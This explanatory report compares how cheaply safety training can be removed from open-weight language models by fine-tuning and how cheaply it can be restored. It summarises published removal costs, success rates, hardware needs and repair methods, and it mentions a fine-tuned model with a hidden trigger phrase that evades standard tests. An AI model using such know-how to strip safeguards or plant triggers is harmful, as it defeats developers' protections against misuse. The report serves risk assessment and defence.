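# Does cheap realignment of open-weight AI models also mean cheap dealignment?

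## What the two costs are and how to count them

An open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually build in safeguards before release, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests or a lack of dangerous knowledge. Anyone who has the parameters can then train the model further, which can remove the safeguards or restore them. Dealignment means removing or weakening a model's safeguards after release, on purpose or by accident. Realignment means restoring safeguards to a model that has lost them. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "misalignment" for deliberate dealignment by an attacker.

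In published experiments, realignment and dealignment are often both cheap, but that alone doesn't show whether the cost of one predicts the cost of the other. The answer affects how much easy realignment should reassure a developer or regulator.

### Weights, knowledge and refusals

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training means running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model makes a file of about 16 gigabytes.

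*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard order of training, in which developers pretrain a model on a very large body of text and then post-train it. Post-training typically combines imitation of example answers with reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for good output. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Safety training is usually part of post-training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or show it two answers and mark the refusal as the better one.

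A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well contain the explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a routing problem, in which pretraining leaves the model with representations of harmful content and safety training directs them towards a refusal instead of an answer. If the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data (data filtering), the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and an attacker has to supply that knowledge as well as change the behaviour. Safety training and data filtering can score the same on a test that uses only the model's replies, although undoing them may take quite different amounts of work.

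As a good first approximation, pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training determines what the model shows, but the two roles overlap somewhat. The paper *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the pretraining mix improved a model's later alignment, on top of what post-training did. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with chess-playing models, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before.

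The comparison excludes external filters on a model's inputs and outputs, because a user who runs the model at home can leave them off.

### From cheap repair to cheap removal

Guo and colleagues give about the clearest case for a link between easy realignment and easy dealignment. They tested benign fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of harmless data, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After 100 examples, the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from under 8 percent to between 60 and 86 percent. Ten safety examples then brought it back to zero.

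The argument that easy repair implies easy removal goes roughly like this. If ten examples can turn a compliant model into a refusing one, the two models must differ only in some small, shallow way. The difference is the same size in either direction, so a little training should also turn the refusing model into the compliant one.

There is something to this, but closeness alone doesn't show that moving between the two states takes little training in both directions. The distance is the same each way, but the training required may not be, because training moves a model only where the examples push it. The targets also differ in size, since a dealigned model only has to stop refusing, while a properly realigned one has to refuse harmful requests and still answer everything else. Repair may also take little training because most of the effects of the original safety training remain and can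 be reactivated. In that case, restoring a safeguard would be much easier than installing one, and the ease of repair would be little evidence about other kinds of safeguards, especially those that rely on the model lacking certain knowledge.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar pair of numbers. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it broadly misbehave, and further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code undid most of the damage. The researchers caution that the result covers only this kind of misbehaviour, not misaligned behaviour in general. The figures also don't show that removing alignment takes fifty times as many examples as restoring it, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset and nobody had shown that fewer examples wouldn't be enough.

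People tend to run three questions together here, and each needs its own evidence.

- Is each operation cheap? Two separate measurements answer this, one for removal and one for repair.
- Does the cheapness of one imply the cheapness of the other? Two low numbers from the same model do not settle it. They fit a real link, and they fit equally well with the duller explanation that all short fine-tuning runs on small models are cheap. A better test is to make removal harder and see whether repair gets harder along with it.
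- Who can apply each operation, and to which copy? Zhang, Li and colleagues have in mind a company that realigns an untrusted third-party model before offering it to customers. The company controls that copy, so the repair works. The same repair does nothing to a copy on the disk of someone who removed the safeguards on purpose and likes the result.

The last of these does not depend on training costs. Even if realignment were free and dealignment expensive, a person holding a dealigned copy would still have no reason to realign it.

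### What a fair comparison has to record

Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure tampering in different ways, including by tokens, training steps, compute and effort, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. They note that thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that withstands such an attack may be less robust than it sounds. Any comparison of removal with repair should therefore record the same seven things for both.

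- The starting model. Removal starts from the developer's release and repair starts from a damaged model, so a repair figure means little without a description of the damage. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples after a 100-example run, but 50 after a run of 5,000. Models differ as well: Google's Gemma 2 held out against most of the methods that Zhang, Li and colleagues tried on it, and some attempts to "repair" a Gemma 2 that had never really broken left it less safe.
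- The examples: how many, of what kind, and how the experimenters chose them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. At first 40 safe examples seemed to fix it at once, and the fix survived a second round of bad advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could go bad again.
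- Compute, in arithmetic operations, with the hardware and the running time.
- Money, covering labour and data as well as rented chips.
- Skill. Inventing a method, following a published one and downloading someone else's result demand very different people. Data, compute, money and skill together make up the attack budget, and a repair has a budget of the same form.
- The success test, with its threshold. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, yet showed no strong signal on StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests. One test would call those models broken and the other would nearly pass them. Attack success rate has a blind spot of its own, since a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero.
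- The utility left afterwards, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. The 100 harmless examples that broke Llama 3.1 in Guo and colleagues' main test also took it from 69 to 55 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Qwen 2.5 lost about 5 points. An attacker who wants a capable model has got rather less from that Llama than the attack success rate suggests.

### The first success and the copies

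Each of the seven entries describes one successful run. The first person to dealign a model pays for the method, the data, the failed attempts and the testing. Everyone after that can download the result and pay only for the download. If the first success costs F and each copy costs c, n users together spend F + nc, or F/n + c each.

A safeguard that works by raising F adds little to the average cost when many people share the result. Suppose a better safeguard raises the cost of the first success from $10 to $10,000, and one person pays it and then shares the model with a thousand users. The average cost rises by only about $10 per user. The safeguard still achieves something if nobody with $10,000 wants to try, or if those who succeed keep the model to themselves, but showing either would take evidence about how people behave. So far, people do share. In *Can open-weight models ever be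 safe*, the Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on the hosting site Hugging Face with the guardrails deliberately removed. Someone has already paid F for those models.

Copying lowers the cost of repair in the same way, because a developer can publish one repaired version and anyone can download it for c. However, the repaired and dealigned versions appeal to different users.

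### Estimating the compute

For the compute entry there is a standard rule of thumb, and it takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the 6 in an appendix. To produce a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many, which adds another 4. The rule ignores attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in the models that paper examined.

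Fine-tuning follows the same formula, provided one counts tokens as the model meets them. A token that the model sees in two passes over the data counts twice, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) spells out for its own training runs. Take an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 examples of 500 tokens, each seen five times:

D = 100 × 500 × 5 = 250,000 tokens

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^16 operations

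Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the figure that *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists for a Llama model of that size. That is 60 million times as many. N cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio would be the same for a model ten times larger trained on the same two quantities of text.

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) converts operations into time by dividing them by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed in use. For Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent use. On those assumptions, a single H100 would need the following times for an 8-billion-parameter model.

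| Training run | Tokens processed | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, five passes | 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.4 seconds |
| 100 examples, five passes | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 24 seconds |
| 5,000 examples, five passes | 12.5 million | 6 × 10^17 | 20 minutes |
| Pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 46 years |
| Pretraining, 36 trillion tokens (as for Qwen3-8B) | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 110 years |

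The formula doesn't depend on what the examples teach. Training on a hundred refusals costs the same as training on a hundred answers of the same length, so the formula applies to both removal and repair but can't be used to find a difference between them. If one costs more, it must be because it needs more examples, more passes, more failed runs, or data that are harder to get.

Regulation based on compute is poorly suited to detecting either realignment or dealignment. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that, under the Commission's indicative criterion, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 15-trillion-token model, that threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 20 million times the compute used in the 100-example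 run.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active parameters. People also often fine-tune by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. N then includes the frozen weights as well as the adapter, because, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) notes, the frozen weights still take part in the calculation. Freezing them saves at most about a third of the operations, the share otherwise used to compute their updates.

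### What the estimate leaves out

The most immediate omission from the 24-second estimate is memory. Training every weight in a model means storing the weights, the planned changes to them and some running averages, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. The arithmetic behind the 24 seconds is correct, but someone with one H100 would need an adapter or another way to save memory to achieve it. Adapters save far more memory than computation, which is a large part of their appeal.

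The count should also include failed runs and testing. The Commission lets providers leave out failed experiments and evaluations when they add up training compute. That makes sense for gauging how capable a model might be, but it understates the compute an attacker or a repairer needs. Fifty attempts at 24 seconds each take 20 minutes. Producing 500-token replies to 330 harmful requests, the number in one widely used test set, takes about 2.6 × 10^15 operations, a fifth of the training run, not counting the work of judging the replies.

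Even a run that works first time takes longer than the formula suggests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one short safety example, repeated ten times. By the rule of 6, that should take a fraction of a second on an H100, but they recorded 0.02 GPU-hours, a little over a minute. Presumably most of that went on loading the model and other overhead. They had also used an optimisation procedure to pick the example from 256 candidates, and a full account of the repair would include that search.

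Preparing the data could be the most important omission. Refusals are easy to write, and an existing model can produce hundreds of them. How easily an attacker can get the material they need depends on the safeguard. If the model only refuses, Guo and colleagues' harmless examples show that the attacker may need no dangerous material at all. If the developer has kept the knowledge out of the model, someone has to find the missing material and check that it is correct. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how much of an obstacle this is, and counting operations won't answer it.

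## Estimating what it costs to remove safeguards

Since 2023, researchers have published the costs of actual safeguard removals, which are a better guide than the 24-second estimate. Even the early removals were cheap enough for a student to afford.

### What the early studies paid

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo because its weights were never released. They then gave both models 330 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that a judge model gave its top score for harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost under 20 cents and raised that share from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3 to 50 percent with ten examples, which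 took only five updates to the weights, and to 80 percent with a hundred.

They then fine-tuned both models on harmless instruction data to see whether customers could weaken the safeguards unintentionally. On Alpaca, a popular dataset, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. This was much less damage than the deliberate attack did, and less than Guo and colleagues got from harmless data in 2026. But it added no cost, because the user was already paying to fine-tune the model for another purpose.

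Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested whether safeguards could be deliberately removed from different developers' models. They fine-tuned eight models from five organisations, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using 100 examples and up to one GPU-hour for each. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of 200 harmful questions before fine-tuning, and between 98 and 99.5 percent afterwards. Fifty examples were enough to bring the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 93 percent, so 100 was more than the minimum. The GPU-hour figure excludes the work of checking all 100 examples by hand.

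Two overlapping teams with members at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, estimated what it costs to remove safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200, or at most 133 GPU-hours at their price of $1.50 per hour. They estimated that the compute for pretraining the same model cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times as much. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the largest Llama 2 with a single GPU, again for under $200, this time including the cost of generating the data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, while the modified model refused 5.

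By mid-2024, removing the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took five minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and cost under $0.50, according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024). The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50.

The drop from $200 to $2.50 overstates the technical progress. Lermen and colleagues' budget covered making the data, whereas Volkov reused data from the two earlier projects and counted only GPU time. Volkov also describes a longer decline, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is an extrapolation from another group's fine-tuning run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The series also compares models of similar ability, not similar size. An early Llama with 65 billion parameters scored about the same as Llama 3 with 8 billion. That difference alone cuts the compute about eightfold by the rule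 of 6.

Some policy writing still uses the 2023 prices. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* for restricting access to the most capable models, partly because a few hundred dollars can strip an open model's safety training. They cite the four 2023 studies, but the lower 2024 prices would have supported their argument better.

### Where removal stands in 2026

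Each of the early teams chose its own models, attacks and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models under one protocol with nine kinds of tampering. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering (discussed in a later section).

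For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts with different settings, or 7,560 runs if every pairing got all 40. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, and a model that weakened would be little help to anyone planning harm.

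The harm score comes from StrongReject's grader, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model answered 80 percent of requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most damaging attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of method made little difference, so an attacker probably doesn't need to know which one is best. The six harmful kinds of fine-tuning led to average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models.

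More post-training by the developer didn't reliably make models safer after tampering either. Post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than versions that had only been pretrained, but post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

TamperBench measures damage, not money, but the 40 attempts supply something the older prices lack, since those mostly describe a single successful run. The computing bill for a removal is roughly:

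cost ≈ number of runs × GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour

At Volkov's 2024 prices, 40 runs on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost under $20, and 30 runs on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost under $75. Even if testing each attempt cost as much as training it, the larger job would stay under $150. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they combine one team's prices with the number of runs in another team's search. For models whose only safeguard is refusal, a few days of a competent person's time would probably cost more than the computing.

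*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a version of its own gpt-oss model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The result shows that safeguards on a 2025 model with extensive safety training could still be removed without lowering those scores. But it is weak evidence about what removal would cost an outsider, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning and has far better training infrastructure than most attackers.

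The table lists the main results. Example counts for the three Palisade projects come from Volkov, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Study | Model | Examples | Compute or money | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% | – |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | 100 | – | 0.3% → 80.0% | – |
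| Qi and colleagues, harmless data | Llama 2, 7B | Alpaca dataset | – | 0.3% → 16.1% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2, 13B | 100 | Up to 1 GPU-hour | 0% → 99.5% | Average of six tests: 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2, 13B | About 18,000 | Under $200 | 1% → 98% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70B | About 5,000 | Under $200, one GPU | 5% → 99% | MMLU: 62 → 63 |
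| Volkov | Llama 3, 8B | Two sets, about 18,000 and 5,000 | Under $0.50 | 4% → 96% (chemical and biological requests) | MMLU: 58 → 57; school maths: 76 → 68 |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 70B | As above | Under $2.50 | 7% → 96% (same requests) | MMLU: 72 → 74; school maths: 92 → 87 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B | 64 | 30 attempts | StrongReject score of 0.86 afterwards | – |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3, 70B | 64 | 30 attempts | StrongReject score of 0.93 afterwards | – |

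The number of examples used ranges from 10 to 18,000 and has no obvious relation to model size. Most teams picked a number that worked and didn't look for the smallest one, so these counts are better read as upper limits on how many are needed. The models mostly kept their utility. The clearest loss is in Volkov's maths scores, but those come from shortened versions of the standard tests, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

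### What the success rates measure

The success rates in the table were not all measured the same way. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring attack success in the literature, 8 of which use a custom set of prompts. A difference of 10 points between two rows may therefore reflect only the choice of test.

Some of the tests are also poor. Gade and colleagues got their 98 percent on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions, by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases. They found that 24 of the instructions were slight variations on how to build a bomb, and that few involved biological weapons. So they wrote a second test and paid people to read the answers. The raters found the altered model between moderately and very helpful. This is better evidence that the safeguards were removed than the absence of refusal phrases, but the raters didn't try to follow the answers.

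In HarmBench, the test Volkov used, a model mostly gets credit for attempting the harmful task, so malware that fails to compile still counts. The copyright questions are stricter, and the model passes only by reproducing the protected text correctly. With its safeguards removed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 went from 4 to 96 percent on chemical and biological requests, while its copyright score fell from 27 to 17. Losing its refusals didn't help the model recite protected text, and most of these tests don't check whether the answers are correct.

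The "before" figures also need some care, because they describe how a model responds to plain requests, and many people know other ways to word them. When Lermen and colleagues added a simple jailbreak (a wording that gets round the safety training) to each prompt, the Llama 2 models refused only 35 to 55 percent of the time, even without fine-tuning. An attacker with no training budget could already get a good part of what fine-tuning offers, at least from those models.

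A model can also score low on a test of harmfulness and still be unsafe. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2 percent of their requests, hardly more than the original. When they added a hidden trigger phrase to the same requests, the rate rose to 63.3 percent. Anyone who checks a fine-tuned model from an unknown source with only a standard list of prompts could miss this behavior.

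### What removal gives the attacker

The research organisation FAR.AI has tried to measure what an attacker gains by removing a model's safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

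The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to the model and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They settle for multiplying two separate measurements. Accuracy (a) is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Compliance (c) is the model's tendency to answer a separate set of openly harmful questions. If removal leaves accuracy alone, then:

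safety gap = a × (c after removal − c before removal)

Suppose removing safeguards raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent in two hypothetical models. The small one has an accuracy of 50 percent, so its gap is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The large one has an accuracy of 80 percent, so its gap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The removal worked equally well on both, but the attacker gets more from the large one because its answers are more accurate.

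FAR.AI found something similar in real models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, compares five Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters on biology. With their safeguards removed, the models complied with most dangerous requests. Larger models were more accurate, and the gap between the versions with and without safeguards was wider. Fine-tuning removed the safeguards using 51 examples. A second method needs no training and did less harm to the quality of the models' ordinary answers.

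The direction of this result seems solid, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing but answers every question would score about 0.25. Picking the right answer from four is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* has the same difficulty with chemistry.

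In that 2025 paper, open-weight models kept their multiple-choice scores after they stopped refusing requests. Their accuracy on open-ended versions of the questions showed no clear trend, and the researchers doubted that their open-ended test measured dangerous capability properly.

Even a rough measurement of the gap gives a developer information that the usual safety tests don't. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards off. A developer who tests only the version that refuses learns c before removal, which is the only number in the formula that an attacker can change for a few dollars.

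### Size as a barrier

Few people can train the largest open-weight models, but this makes them fairly safe from safeguard removal only if safeguards get harder to remove as models grow, or if the hardware needed to remove them costs more than attackers can pay.

There is little sign that larger models are harder to dealign, beyond the extra compute their size requires. Hossain and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning took Llama 3 70B to 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. They tested only two large models and call the experiments preliminary. Volkov's running time rose ninefold between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, almost in proportion to the number of parameters, so the work per parameter stayed about the same.

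Hardware is the better argument, and memory is the main constraint. An attacker who trains only an adapter can store the frozen weights at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so they take up half a gigabyte per billion parameters. Lermen and colleagues give 35 gigabytes as the minimum for a 70-billion-parameter model at that precision. The table below extends this calculation to larger models, assuming 80-gigabyte H100s, some spare memory for training, and a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Gade and colleagues used $1.50 in 2023, and Volkov's larger bill implies at most $3.33 in 2024, so an evaluator should use the current price.

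| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100s for the 4-bit version | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 | $72 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 | $72 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | 4 | $288 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 8 | $576 |

Renting a server with eight H100s for a day costs less than many laptops. Model size looks like a barrier to removing safeguards because buying such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Even at ten times the assumed rental price, a day would cost under $6,000, which would deter a teenager with little money but not a criminal group with even modest funds.

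The computation adds little to this. Trillion-parameter models usually have a mixture-of-experts design. A model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token needs less than half as many operations as Llama 3 70B for the same training run.

Skill may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of renting hardware. FAR.AI's toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight H100s, but it doesn't support compressed models or training across several servers. Until somebody publishes code that works for larger models, anyone attacking one would have to adapt the software themselves, and most people who can follow a published recipe lack the experience to do that.

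Size limits who can use a very large model. Running one takes nearly as much memory as training an adapter for it, and the user pays for that memory for as long as the model is in use. Anyone who can afford to run a trillion-parameter model for a month can therefore afford the hardware to remove its safeguards, and according to FAR.AI's measurements, they would gain more from doing so than with a small model.

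Dollar figures from actual removals are available only for models with up to 70 billion parameters. FAR.AI had tested the training part of its toolkit only up to that size, so its 405-billion-parameter result is evidence of what such a model can do without safeguards, but not of what removing them costs. For a trillion-parameter model, $576 a day is a reasonable guess at the cost of renting the hardware, but the number of days an attacker would need is much less certain.

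## Estimating what it costs to restore safeguards

In published experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the final repair run took between half a second and two hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, two hours on one GPU would cost $6, so repair looks about as cheap as removal. However, a repairer has more work to do besides that run than an attacker does. The repairer has to notice that a model has lost its safeguards, restore them without spoiling what the owner fine-tuned it to do, and check the result.

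### Retraining, weight editing and quantization

The most direct repair is to train the damaged model a little more on harmful requests paired with refusals. This repeats the original safety training with far less data. Too much of it can make a model refuse ordinary requests or lose skills, so people often mix in examples of the tasks it should keep doing. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the damaged model to match the original model's output probabilities on harmful requests and its own pre-repair probabilities on ordinary tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this took 1,500 examples and about 16 minutes.

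Someone who has the original model can also edit the damaged model's weights directly. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe how an existing method called RESTA does this. The repairer fine-tunes a copy of the original on harmful data, subtracts the unsafe copy's weights from the original's, and adds the difference to the damaged model:

repaired = damaged + λ × (original − unsafe copy)

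The number λ sets the strength of the repair. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.40 in the unsafe copy and 0.43 in the damaged model. Then λ = 1 gives 0.53 and λ = 0.5 gives 0.48. Repairing all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 seconds, after 140 seconds of preparation. Choosing λ is the hard part. When Li and colleagues increased it, a maliciously fine-tuned model's share of safe responses rose from 10.5 to 74.4 percent, but the same setting reduced a harmless dialogue-summarising model's score on its own task from 50.4 to 6.3 percent.

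Many people already quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, and there is some freedom in how to do the rounding. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use that freedom to repair the model:

1. They run harmful and harmless requests through the original model and fit a simple classifier in each layer that tells the two apart by the model's internal activity. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model, and they can reuse the classifiers for any fine-tuned version of it.
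2. They quantize the damaged model one layer at a time, using 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests as a guide.
3. In each layer, they adjust the scaling and clipping of the numbers so that activity on harmless requests stays much the same, while activity on harmful requests moves back to the harmful side of the classifier.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on data that was 10 percent harmful. After the repair, the attack success rate fell from 44.2 to 8.7 percent, and the MMLU score fell from 48.3 to 47.8. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, or 1.4 GPU-hours on a slower A6000. It used 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 for ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter.

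This is cheap, but it didn't restore the original model's near-zero attack success rate. Stronger compression, with both weights and activations at 4 bits, lowered the rate to 2.9 percent but also lowered the MMLU score to 28, where guessing would score about 25. Tan and colleagues conclude that the low rate only reflects a broken model. They tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Repair with a single example

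Zhang, He and colleagues' *Safety at One Shot* reports the repair that used the fewest examples, just one. The researchers collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had the original Llama 2 write the refusals. They chose among these examples by solving two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, they fine-tuned the damaged model on the selected example. In the outer problem, they searched for the selection that kept the model close to the original on harmful requests and close to the fine-tuned version on ordinary tasks. The selected example was a short refusal to a question about bypassing security checks.

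The choice of safety example matters quite a lot. Zhang, He and colleagues damaged Llama 2's safeguards with 100 harmful examples, raising its attack success rate to 95.2 percent. Each of three general refusals lowered the rate to 0.3 percent or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4 percent and one about financial advice left it at 15.2 percent. Using more safety examples barely improved safety and noticeably reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

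They then used the winning example on several models, measuring attack success on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues' study.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

The repair also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples. Models that had learned to write database queries, solve maths problems or summarise dialogues kept those skills almost unchanged. Larger models didn't need more training, since Llama 2 versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over the example.

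Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on database queries and compared the cost of their repair with that of seven other methods. The GPU-hours exclude the fine-tuning itself.

| Method | When it acts | Attack success rate | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | – |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 14.6% | 1.09 |
| Lisa | During fine-tuning | 12.0% | 0.20 |
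| BackdoorAlign | During fine-tuning | 6.9% | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | During fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | During fine-tuning | 0% | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After fine-tuning | 10.8% | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | After fine-tuning | 2.1% | 1.33 |
| One safety example | After fine-tuning | 0% | 0.02 |

The single example does much better than the seven other methods, but the comparison is not like for like. Five of those methods try to prevent damage and only Antidote and DirectionAlign repair it afterwards, so the 0.02 and 2.45 GPU-hours were spent on different tasks. The damage was also mild. Fine-tuning on database queries had raised the attack success rate to only 15.4 percent, compared with 95 percent or more after deliberate attacks.

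### Heavier damage and reusable patches

Li and colleagues retested the one-example repair and got much worse results. On Llama 3.1 8B, it made every response safe after an attack with 100 harmful examples, but only 67 percent after 500 and 13 percent after 1,000. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, 36, 53 and 2 percent of responses were safe after the same three attack sizes.

This conflicts with Zhang, He and colleagues' finding that the number of harmful examples made no difference. The three attacks in the retest differed in their datasets as well as their number of examples, so the kind of data may explain part of the drop. The two teams also used different safety tests. Even so, someone repairing a model without knowing how it was damaged shouldn't count on one example being enough.

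Li and colleagues' own method, TRACE, trains an adapter in advance to repair models with different degrees of damage. The researchers damage a copy of the original model slightly, then train the adapter to make this copy refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks. They repeat these two steps, damaging the copy a little more each time. The finished adapter works as a patch for other fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

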